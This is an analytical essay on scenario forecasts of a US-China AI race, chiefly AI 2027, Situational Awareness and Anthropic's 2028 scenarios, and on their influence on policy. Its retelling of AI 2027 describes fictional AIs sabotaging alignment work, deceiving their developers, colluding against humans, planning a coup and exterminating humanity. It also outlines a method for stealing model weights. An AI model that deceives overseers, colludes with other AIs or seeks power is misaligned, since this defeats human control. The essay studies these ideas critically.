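# Scenario forecasts of an AI race with China and their influence on policy

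## Scenario forecasts and the idea of an AI race with China

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of one possible future, which its authors offer as a serious estimate, a warning or a recommendation. Since 2024 several widely read examples have dealt with the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI). *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, appeared in June 2024, and *AI 2027* followed in April 2025. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028, and *AI 2040: Plan A* also appeared. All of them describe future events involving China, so China's role in them is invented.

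Finding out whether a fictional scenario about a rival state changes what officials believe requires evidence about its readers. Even without that evidence, we can be fairly confident about some of the ways it should and should not influence them. A scenario can legitimately draw attention to a possibility that officials have neglected, or show how one decision might lead to another. It cannot supply evidence about the rival, because the author decides what the Chinese leadership does. A reader who finishes it more certain of Beijing's intentions has adopted the author's assumption.

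### Prediction, warning and recommendation

Scenario forecasts are used as predictions, warnings and policy recommendations, and readers often confuse the three. A prediction claims that something will probably happen, and events can refute it. A warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts. If officials heed it and the disaster never comes, the warning has succeeded even though the scenario was wrong as a prediction. A recommendation shows a policy in operation, and should be judged by whether the policy would really have the effects described. How likely any government is to adopt it is a separate question.

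*AI 2027* mixes these uses, since it has two endings that cannot both come true. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a hostile commentary from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes one called "Slowdown", in which safety regulation leads to beneficial AI, and another called "Race", which finishes in galactic domination. It calls the whole scenario "speculative science fiction". That is fair comment on how much of the scenario is invented, but whether the warning is sound depends on the causal steps.

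A probability forecast, unlike a scenario, attaches a number to a defined event, so anyone can score it once the date has passed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, collects many such forecasts for the arrival of human-level AI. Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and its human authors directed and checked it. In 2020, the median date on the forecasting platform Metaculus was about 2070; by early 2026, it was roughly 2033. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task.

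Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given course of action would change that chance. A scenario fills this gap by describing who acts, in what order and to what effect. But each uncertain step makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. At 80 percent a step, the chance is about 11 percent. Yet readers tend to judge a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts, which psychologists call the conjunction effect. Defenders of *AI 2027* and similar scenarios reply that the detail obliges critics to say which step they find implausible. That helps debate, but it is not a reason to believe the whole scenario.

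A policy paper also differs from a scenario in how it presents its argument. Its author states a problem, compares options and argues for one of them, often saying little about the future that the argument assumes. A scenario makes its argument through the plot. If the president in a story tightens chip restrictions in March and the Chinese laboratories have fallen behind by autumn, the reader absorbs a claim about how well chip restrictions work without the evidence that a policy paper would be expected to provide.

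Scenarios can be useful for planning even if they are improbable. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think one unlikely, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AI forecasts in the same way, choosing futures that are plausible and consequential and that require preparation. But planning for a secret Chinese project to build superhuman AI gives an official no reason to believe that one exists. The RAND team also left comparisons between countries out of their review, so the surveys and models they assess tell a scenario's author more about when powerful AI might arrive than about who would have it first.

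### How a lead is supposed to become dominance

The race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are competing to build the most powerful AI first and that the winner gains lasting dominance. This claim depends on a series of linked technical ideas.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. Definitions vary, and forecast dates differ considerably depending on the definition used. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

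Much of the race narrative depends on the transition from AGI to superintelligence. If AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, each generation speeds up the development of the next, and years of progress might fit into months or weeks. A country that entered this period six months ahead could leave it with far more capable systems than its rival. In the race narrative, this gap would give the leading country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival.

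Both steps are in dispute. Some researchers expect shortages of hardware and data, or diminishing returns, to put a decade or more between AI that can automate research and true superintelligence. Others doubt that being first matters so much. Sarma and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that in past technological revolutions power shifted towards the country that was best at diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use across an economy or an army. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors. If AI follows that pattern, a lead of a few months in developing it would matter little. The counter-argument is that a sufficiently capable AI could help deploy itself, which no historical case can test.

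The other terms concern how a country keeps or loses a lead. Compute means the specialised chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Export controls are US and allied rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China in order to keep Chinese compute scarce. A rival can still obtain a model by stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. A ban on chip sales does not prevent either, although a rival still needs chips to run a stolen model.

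Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, complicates the idea of winning an AI race. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) reason in their *AGI Safety Literature Review* that when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the more intelligent one will typically get its way. A government that reached superintelligence first might therefore gain nothing if its system's goals differed from its own. Rushing makes that outcome more likely if it reduces safety work, which is why researchers worried about alignment were among the early critics of talk of a race.

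### The race narrative before the scenarios, 2017 to 2022

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's English version, *Full Translation* (2017), the council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and sets out to build a "first-mover advantage". China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The target for the core AI industry was 150 billion yuan by 2020 and more than one trillion by 2030.

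An American reader looking for a challenge could find one in the plan, but it also admits that China lagged in core algorithms and high-end chips, and it discusses ageing, medical care and industrial upgrading at length. Its 2030 targets concern research, industrial output, training centres and regulation. Seeking leadership in these areas is ambitious, but it is different from believing that whoever builds one decisive machine will dominate everyone else.

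Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing to China from this moment. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest to the space race in an article they paid *The Atlantic* to publish. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would rule the world, a remark commentators have repeated ever since. The narrower idea of a race to AGI was also circulating. According to the *New Yorker*, as Transformer relays it, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The *Transformer* article is a critic's history, and its dates and quotations deserve more trust than its judgments about motive. It draws on its writer's forthcoming paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has opposed race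 rhetoric since 2017.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, written in November 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an early warning about the dangers of an actual race and, separately, the dangers of talking as if there were one. They accepted that the talk reflected something real, including China's announced goals, but worried that it would encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and raise the risk of conflict. They looked for other ways to describe AI development that might foster collaboration. The paper shared the best-paper award at a leading conference on AI ethics in 2018. In May of that year, Everitt and colleagues noted that "arms race" rhetoric was growing against expert advice. Experts had advised, among other things, presenting AGI less as a winner-take-all race, because a race implies a winner, and a hurried race that puts safety second would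 probably produce a very unsafe AGI.

Security analysts objected on other grounds. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, accepted that an arms race was coming but rejected the idea that it would be between only two countries. It argued that AI is software with many civilian uses, closer to electricity than to a battleship, so many states and some armed groups would compete in many separate races. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) went further, arguing that the arms-race narrative misrepresented the risks and created new ones. Both papers based their arguments on incentives, before there was much evidence to test them.

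Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) under a 2018 defence bill. Its 15 members came from technology, business, universities and the security services, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was its chair. The commission published its final report in March 2021. In the opening *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, its leaders told Americans that their country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The Washington Times (2021) quoted the report's central demand, that the United States "must win the AI competition", and its description of China as a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications. The commissioners asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

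On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced two export control rules that aimed to restrict China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips, develop and maintain supercomputers, and manufacture advanced semiconductors. The law firm Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) calls the rules a sweeping change. Transformer also lists model weights among the restricted items, but the full title of the main rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), names only computing and chipmaking items, supercomputers and changes to a list of restricted organisations.

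The government's motives are harder to establish. In its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the chips' military applications. Transformer adds a second motive, the belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. But by Transformer's own chronology, talk of imminent AGI and decisive strategic advantage became popular in US policy circles only after the release of ChatGPT, a month after the controls. Most likely, a broad narrative about technological leadership was enough to produce the chip rules, and the AGI version spread among officials during 2023 and 2024.

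The chip controls preceded *Situational Awareness* by twenty months and *AI 2027* by two and a half years.

### Three links in a claim of influence

Anyone who claims that a scenario influenced policy has to establish that officials read it or heard its argument from someone who had, that their beliefs changed, and that the scenario caused the change.

The 2021 commission's report shows how hard it can be to establish that a report influenced policy, even in a favourable case. Congress had asked for the report, so officials almost certainly knew of it. The commissioners wanted tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and the government imposed some controls nineteen months later. But *WIRED*, as summarised by Transformer, traced the key work on the controls to a handful of people, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission before he joined the White House science office. Matheny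 had helped to prepare the report, so he did not need it to persuade him. The report and the policy may both have come from beliefs that he and his colleagues already held.

Influence on policy is harder to show for the scenarios, because the race narrative had already circulated in Washington for seven years when the first of them appeared. An official who spoke of beating China after reading *AI 2027* might have said the same thing in 2021, and may have read it because he already agreed with it.

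Each link therefore requires its own kind of evidence. An official's statement that he read the text, or a record of a briefing, is enough to show exposure. Sales and download figures are not enough, because they do not identify the readers. Showing a change of belief requires some evidence of what the person thought beforehand. The best evidence of causation is a comparison with similar people who did not read the text, ideally with readers chosen at random. Without such a comparison, an investigator can look for an idea, date or phrase that was absent from the older race narrative, appeared first in the scenario and then appeared in an official's reasoning. A call for tighter chip controls does not meet this test, because tighter controls were already US policy in 2022.

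## AI 2027 and the part it gives China

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrival of superhuman AI in dated chapters, most of which cover a single month. An American company leads, and a Chinese company is a few months behind. The Chinese side gets far fewer pages, but American officials and executives repeatedly cite how close China is as their reason for not slowing down.

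### How the authors wrote it

The AI Futures Project published the scenario online on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who had published a shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. He and his co-authors concede that the earlier scenario got many things wrong, but they credit it with foreseeing, more than a year before ChatGPT, $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports. Co-author Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy and did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Romeo Dean was finishing two computer science degrees at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the others' text in a more engaging style.

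The author biographies in AI 2027 mention no work on China. More than 100 people gave feedback on the scenario, and AI 2027 singles out dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work among them. These reviewers were well suited to judging how fast AI models will improve, but less so to judging how the General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party would respond.

The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and repeatedly asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times. About 25 tabletop exercises, structured role-plays in which participants act for governments or companies in a developing crisis, also informed the text. The team says they were not aiming for any particular outcome. They wrote the "race" ending first, then added the "slowdown"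 ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

Writing this way helps make each step plausible given the one before. But an early guess about China carries over into every later chapter, and a reader who doubts that guess can't easily tell how much of the rest depends on it.

AI 2027 also has research supplements on timelines, the speed of progress once AI can automate coding, compute, the goals of AI systems, and security. The compute supplement gives the reasoning behind the share of the world's chips that the scenario assigns to China. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) covers the security of the leading American and Chinese projects, the hacking abilities of AI systems, and the chance that an AI could take control of the servers it runs on. It adapts a scale of security levels from RAND, separating the protection of model weights from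 the protection of algorithmic secrets, the research ideas that make training more efficient. Readers can use the supplements to check the chip counts and the plausibility of the theft, but none of them covers Chinese politics.

### From "China Wakes Up" to the theft

The leading American company in the story is OpenBrain, a fictional stand-in for whichever laboratory is ahead. Its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent, represents firms such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. OpenBrain uses its own AI systems to speed up AI research. Agent-1 makes progress on algorithms 50 percent faster in early 2026, and Agent-2 triples the pace by January 2027.

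China enters the story in the chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up". Until then the General Secretary has favoured manufacturing and distrusted software companies. His lack of support, together with US export controls, has left China with about 12 percent of the world's AI compute. Kokotajlo and colleagues put this at the equivalent of three million Nvidia H100s, their standard for a 2024 AI chip. China has added half of that since mid-2025, with about 800,000 from Huawei's production, 450,000 from smuggling and 250,000 from legal imports.

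Hawks in the party then persuade the General Secretary that he can no longer ignore the race towards AGI, and he starts to nationalise AI research. Chinese companies begin by sharing ideas, and by the end of the year they share model weights and divide up work between their datacentres. China builds a Centralised Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant datacentre for DeepCent and guarded housing for researchers. The DeepCent-led collective now has almost half of the country's AI compute, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the zone. A short summary of AI 2027 gives the zone 10 percent of the world's AI compute, about as much as a top American laboratory. But in the full text, the whole country has 10 percent by August 2027 and the zone holds 60 percent of that, or about 6 percent of the world total.

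In AI 2027, chips alone will not let China catch up, so the Chinese government plans to steal OpenBrain's model weights. Its intelligence services expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security, so they wait for a better model. In February 2027, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the US government, and the Chinese leadership orders the theft.

An appendix describes how China steals the weights of Agent-2. An insider with administrator rights, who may be friendly, coerced or unaware, provides access to 25 servers that run copies of the model. Each server sends out a 4 percent fragment of the weights, about 100 gigabytes, slowly enough to avoid an obvious spike in traffic. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. A monitoring system detects an unusual transfer, but too late to stop the theft.

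The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little serious damage because China has cut the zone off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Meanwhile, DeepCent uses the stolen model to work on its technical problems, such as getting many different types of chip to run efficiently together. Within a month or so, the Chinese project uses its hardware almost as well as the Americans use theirs.

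From here on, the authors track DeepCent's position closely:

| Date in the story | Compute | DeepCent compared with OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China has 12% of the world total | About six months behind |
| February 2027 | DeepCent has about half as much as OpenBrain | Obtains Agent-2 by theft |
| August 2027 | China has 10%, OpenBrain 20%, all US companies together 70% | Two months behind |
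| October 2027 | No new figure | Still two months behind |
| November 2027, race ending | No new figure | Three months behind |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | DeepCent has a fifth as much as OpenBrain | Level |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | OpenBrain keeps its large advantage | Slightly behind |

### A two-month lead as a reason to go on

By August 2027 AI systems are doing most AI research, and the White House begins to take superintelligence seriously. Officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenceless in cyberwarfare. They decide they must keep developing more capable AI or lose catastrophically to China. They tighten chip controls again, wiretap OpenBrain's employees and ask the Pentagon for a plan to physically attack Chinese datacentres. Diplomats consider what an arms control treaty might look like, but the administration prefers measures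 that would extend the American lead.

Beijing reaches many of the same conclusions from a weaker position. OpenBrain's systems make its research on algorithms 25 times faster, while DeepCent's make its research only 10 times faster. Chinese doves suggest another theft. Hawks want action against Taiwan, where the manufacturer TSMC makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. China also approaches US diplomats about arms control, without success.

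In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. It has also learned goals that differ from the ones its developers intended, and tests suggest it is sabotaging work on alignment. The safety team wants to shelve it until they understand what is happening. The company's leaders are open to this, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. If OpenBrain paused alone, China could take the lead and, with it, control over the future.

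The same argument returns in October, after a whistleblower has leaked the safety team's memo and the government has set up a joint Oversight Committee with the company. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that DeepCent is still two months behind, and that a slowdown would give up the lead unless the government either sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, both of which they consider extreme and unlikely. In the story, a treaty looks unlikely mainly because Washington does not want one. China had already made overtures about a treaty in August, and by October it has joined European leaders, India, Israel and Russia in demanding a pause.

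Measuring the lead in months also understates it. In September OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, so a two-month lead at that pace equals more than eight years of ordinary progress. Officials with such an advantage would have a great deal to lose, but they could also stop for two or three weeks and still be ahead. Nobody in the American debate proposes a pause with a fixed end, so the choice is between continuing at almost full speed and an open-ended halt that could use up the whole lead.

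### What happens to China in the two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By November DeepCent has slipped to three months behind. The General Secretary realises that the United States could use advanced AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with evidence that the AIs may be misaligned. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the President agrees. In October the argument against pausing was that the lead was too small to risk, so officials who reason in this way would reject a pause whatever the size of the lead.

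DeepCent-2, the next Chinese system, recognises in 2028 that Agent-5 is deceiving the Americans, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. The two systems have different goals but agree to support each other against humans. Each warns its own country's military about terrifying weapons on the other side, and both countries build up huge arsenals of robots and drones. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace settlement under which both countries will replace their systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want America and China to flourish, but it serves the two AIs, and in 2030 it exterminates humanity.

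In the slowdown ending, the committee faces the same gap but votes 6–4 to slow down, because of public pressure and its own fear of misalignment. OpenBrain eventually shuts down Agent-4 and builds a weaker system whose reasoning humans can read. DeepCent catches up by December, as opponents of the slowdown had warned. But the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the five next-largest American AGI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, giving it half of the world's total, and by February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again. American cyberattacks also help, slowing the Chinese project by about 25 percent at first and later by 40 percent.

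By AI 2027's own figures, a pause of a few months would not have let China win the race. Defenders of the decision to race could object that this recovery required the government to take over most of an industry and sabotage a nuclear power's most important project. That is a serious objection, but the White House had already drawn up the plan to pool American compute in August, so the committee in the race ending could have used it too.

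China wants a mutual slowdown in December 2027 and considers going to war if it cannot get one. Neither government trusts the proposed verification methods, and neither acts. DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick safety technique that fails. Its managers make the same choice as the American committee in the race ending, for the same reason.

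The Americans also keep racing in the slowdown ending. In February 2028 their AI gives the President three options: do nothing and let China overtake, race hard enough to defeat China, or make a deal. He chooses to race. In April some of the researchers beg for more time to check Safer-4, a new superintelligent system, but OpenBrain presses on because DeepCent is close behind.

The two AIs resolve the conflict in July with a bargain. DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it cares nothing for China and would betray it in exchange for resources in space. Safer-4, which is loyal to its American masters, accepts and tells the White House everything. The Chinese government hears only about a peace treaty. Around 2030, protests in China lead to a drone-assisted coup, which the AIs have planned for years, and then to elections. Countries join a world government under obvious American control.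 In this hopeful ending, the United States uses AI to change China's regime, as the General Secretary fears it will in the race ending.

### What the plot needs from Beijing

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, depends on the Chinese leadership wanting to win a race to AGI. In the scenario, the Chinese leader starts out suspicious of software and changes his mind in mid-2026, so evidence that Beijing was uninterested in 2025 does not contradict the scenario. The explanation for this change is thin. Hawks warn him that he can no longer ignore the race, and he gives in. AI 2027 explains the Chinese chip supply in much more detail than the decision to use those chips.

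The scenario also depends on China being able to centralise its AI development. Within about a year, competing companies give up their secrets, chips and best researchers to a collective led by one of them, DeepCent. AI 2027 allows for some resistance: at first a fifth of new chips still go elsewhere, because of existing orders and because some companies do not want to contribute everything. According to the main text, DeepCent is using almost all Chinese compute by August 2027, although the figures in a footnote add up to 75 percent. The speed matters because AI 2027 describes centralisation as China's "only advantage".

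The scenario also needs China's theft of Agent-2 to succeed, and it depends on this more than on any other single event. Before the theft, China is six months behind and losing ground on algorithms. By July 2027 the other American companies are only approaching what OpenBrain had in January, although together they have several times as much compute as China. DeepCent is much closer to OpenBrain because it has Agent-2. Without the theft, OpenBrain would probably have had a lead of six months or more when the committee considered a pause in October, and the case against pausing would have been much weaker.

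AI 2027 makes the theft plausible. OpenBrain's security can stop criminal gangs but not a determined state, and its security staff cannot impose measures that would slow down research. After the theft, the company makes a second attempt much harder by closing many of its fast connections to the internet, which AI 2027 describes as a relatively quick fix that slows progress fairly little. If so, OpenBrain could have closed them before the February theft. A reader could reasonably take the scenario as an argument for better security at AI companies rather than for a faster race.

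Finally, AI 2027 depends on Chinese leaders sharing its assumptions about AI. In August 2027 they conclude, like the Americans, that small differences in AI capability will soon mean critical gaps in military power. They weigh similar options and later make similar mistakes with their own AI. A leadership that saw AI mainly as a tool for industry, or doubted that anyone could build superintelligence soon, would have less reason to steal the weights or consider war over Taiwan. The scenario does not explore that possibility.

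For American officials to reject a pause, they only have to believe that DeepCent is two months behind. In the story this belief is correct, because their estimate matches the narrator's. AI 2027 therefore never shows what would happen if Washington raced a rival that was much further behind than its officials believed, which is one of the more serious dangers of acting on a race narrative.

### Objections to the story's logic

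Only the United States and China shape events in *AI 2027*. Russia tries to steal Agent-2 and fails, Britain does not know what OpenBrain has built, European governments hold summits, and the rest of the world watches. This focus is partly justified, because only the American and Chinese projects in the story have enough compute and talent to compete. But it leaves out many ways events could go differently. For example, Taiwan's government makes no decisions in the story, although Taiwan makes most of the chips on which the American lead depends.

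Competition between American companies could have created much of the same pressure as the race with China. Early on, *AI 2027* refers to "twin arms races", one against China and one between US companies. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* says that many early Chinese-language reports retold the scenario with a focus on the technology and did not mention DeepCent or the race between the two countries. The chapters about AI research make sense without China. The political decisions are harder to explain without it, because DeepCent is the only competitor the President cannot order to stop. He can use the law to stop an American competitor, as he does in the slowdown ending.

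China's restraint over Taiwan in AI 2027 is hard to reconcile with the rest of its behaviour. Its leaders consider a blockade or invasion in mid-2026, return to the idea in August 2027 and are preparing for an invasion in December. They believe they are about to lose permanently, and they know that the United States depends on chip factories in Taiwan, close to the Chinese coast, yet they never attack. There could be good reasons, such as fear of nuclear war or of losing their own supply of smuggled chips, but AI 2027 does not give them. The reader cannot tell whether the authors left out a war because they thought it improbable or because it would have ended the story they wanted to tell about AI.

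In an appendix, AI 2027 explains how the two AIs could make their bargain binding even though they do not trust each other. They design a successor whose first priority is to enforce the deal. Each country then gradually replaces its chips, under international inspection, with ones that can run only this successor. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that enforces the treaty, as well as all of its opponent's. Cheating becomes more dangerous as the replacement continues, so neither side has to rely on the other's goodwill.

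This is an ingenious way to enforce the deal, but it leaves open how either AI could be sure of the successor's goals. Both AIs are helping to design it, and both are expert deceivers. AI 2027 predicts that this will be easy once alignment is solved, since anyone who can make a superintelligence follow a specification can make it follow a treaty. But whoever builds such a machine must still prove to an enemy that it will obey. In the scenario, the two governments fail to reach a deal in December 2027 because neither is convinced that technical methods can guarantee the other's honesty. Seven months later they accept a treaty of this kind, largely because their AIs assure them that verification will work.

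### How much the authors claim for it

AI 2027 states that its aim is "predictive accuracy" and that it is not a recommendation. It rejects many of the choices that characters make in both endings, though it agrees with the committee's decision to slow down. The race ending follows what seemed most plausible to the authors. For the slowdown ending, they looked for the most likely way that humans could remain in control from the same starting point, and they acknowledge making optimistic assumptions about alignment. Because that ending was written to reach a chosen result, China's collapse in it is weaker evidence of what they expect from China than the events before the vote.

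AI 2027 also acknowledges that its forecasts become much less certain after 2026. The chapters up to the end of that year extend existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, it says progress could be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. If progress were five times slower, a two-month lag would represent about a fifth as much progress, and the argument against a pause would be much weaker. AI 2027 compares forecasting events after AI systems surpass the best humans in most fields to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The bargains between the rival AIs come in this last and most speculative part.

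The title "AI 2027" has caused its own confusion. On 22 November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one, but their median dates, by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. They therefore thought AGI would more likely than not come after 2027. The mode can be earlier than the median when a forecaster thinks AGI might come soon but also spreads substantial probability over many later years.

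The timing of AGI also affects China's role. In AI 2027, Chinese chips are about three years behind the best that Taiwan makes for American companies, and OpenBrain has not yet learned to protect its weights from a foreign state. If AGI arrived in the 2030s, China would have had longer to improve its chips, and American companies longer to improve their security. The gap between the two sides might then be wider or narrower than two months, and the figures for 2027 would be little help in predicting which.

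## Three other scenarios: Situational Awareness, Anthropic's 2028 paper and AI 2040

The AI 2027 team presented their scenario as a forecast and recommended little. Three other widely read scenarios argue openly for a policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner wants a government-led AI project, the AI company Anthropic wants tighter export controls, and most of the AI 2027 team now want a deal with Beijing. All three scenarios assume that China has excellent engineers, too few advanced chips and models that trail the American ones. They disagree about what China will do next, and each predicts behaviour that would make its own policy look sensible.

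### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him over an alleged leak, an accusation he disputes. The essay is about 165 pages long, and most of it argues from trends. He estimates that bigger training runs and better algorithms together multiply the effective power of AI training about tenfold a year, and concludes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". Automated researchers would then make a decade of progress on algorithms in a year or less. He doesn't discuss how governments would react until the later chapters.

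At the start China is behind and not yet trying very hard. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) to try to outbuild the United States and steal its algorithms once it recognised how valuable AGI is. He thought China could outbuild America because its factories were already making 7-nanometre chips, and because in ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He argued that theft would be easy because American laboratories guarded their research secrets poorly. Unless they improved their security, he expected them to leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

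AI 2027, published ten months later, follows the same sequence of awakening, theft and mobilisation, and its lead author had also worked at OpenAI. The agreement between the two scenarios adds little to the case for either, because their writers came from the same small circle and had no special knowledge of Beijing.

Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to make AI companies protect their research like defence secrets, clear the way for enormous datacentres and power plants on American soil, and bring the leading laboratories into one national effort. He called this effort "The Project" and expected it by 2027 or 2028. The state would not have to own the companies, and its relationship with them might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He argued both that officials would inevitably step in and that they should.

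He dismisses an international safety treaty as fanciful. In his view, governments that took AGI seriously enough to sign one would also see that military supremacy was at stake, and a country that secretly resumed work could reach superintelligence before the other reacted. He relies instead on the United States having a comfortable lead, some of which it could use for alignment work during the most dangerous period. Once the lead was beyond doubt, Washington could offer Beijing a settlement.

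This argument depends on the awakening being inevitable. If the CCP will make an all-out attempt at AGI whatever America does, a national project cannot provoke it into one. If it might not, few things would be more likely to persuade it than a vast, secret American programme whose stated purpose was to gain decisive military power. Aschenbrenner treats the awakening as a matter of time. In 2024 he could point to Chinese industrial capacity and espionage, but these are evidence of what the party could do, not of what it will choose to do.

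He also has money at stake. He founded an investment firm, named after the essay, that bets on the arrival of AGI, and by 2025 it managed well over a billion dollars. Its investments gain if governments and companies spend heavily on chips, datacentres and electricity, as the essay urges them to. Someone who believed the forecast would probably invest the same way, so the firm is little evidence either way about his sincerity, but his financial interest is a reason to check his arguments for urgency more carefully.

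### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028* appeared on 14 May 2026, while President Trump was visiting Beijing. It presents two short scenarios for that year. In one, the United States and its allies have a commanding lead in AI, and in the other, Chinese developers are close behind. The paper has no monthly chapters or characters, so readers cannot see when a policy takes effect or how Beijing responds.

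In the scenario where the US has a commanding lead, American policymakers have tightened export controls, and the best US models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. A breakthrough released by an American lab in 2028 reaches China only in 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, Chinese firms sell mainly to a few autocracies, and Washington uses its advantage to win concessions from Beijing on AI governance and trade.

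In the near-parity scenario, smuggled chips, rented datacentres abroad, looser controls and distillation have kept Chinese models only a few months behind. Beijing has pushed AI into industry and the armed forces faster than the United States has. Chinese hackers have reached more critical infrastructure, and cheap Huawei and Alibaba datacentres have spread through poorer countries.

In the second future, which Anthropic wants to avoid, America's lead in model quality is hardly different from today's. Anthropic estimates that American models were already "at least several months ahead" in 2026, and in the scenario they are still a few months ahead in 2028. The paper's introduction goes further and describes China "even overtaking America", but this does not happen in the scenario itself. The models are more powerful by 2028, however. On this view, a gap that seems tolerable with today's systems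 would become dangerous once AI amounted to what Anthropic calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

The case for export controls depends on compute. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps which found that Huawei would produce 4 percent of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study that puts American compute at about 11 times what China's AI sector would have if Washington strengthened its restrictions. The second comparison is more relevant because it covers the compute that AI developers in each country can use, and Chinese laboratories can train on foreign chips as well as domestic ones. Anthropic itself notes that prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and that the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in South-East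 Asia, where the law on chip sales does not cover remote use.

Chinese developers have much less compute but are only months behind. Anthropic attributes this to export-control evasion and distillation, and infers that stopping both would widen the gap to a year or two. That may well be right, and the paper quotes Chinese executives complaining about the chip shortage. But the inference depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying rather than its own research, which Anthropic doesn't estimate. If most of it comes from China's own research, the same enforcement would produce a smaller lead.

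Anthropic is wary of calling the competition a "race", because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It prefers to describe a continuing contest on four fronts: the quality of models, adoption at home, sales abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. This is more careful than the race narrative, and closer to how most rivalries between states work. Elsewhere, though, Anthropic describes "a race for compute", warns of a neck-and-neck race and hopes that democracies will be "winning in 2028". It also argues that compute helps to produce better algorithms, which help to build better models, which help to build their successors. An advantage that compounds in this way could become permanent, which would give the contest something very like a finish line.

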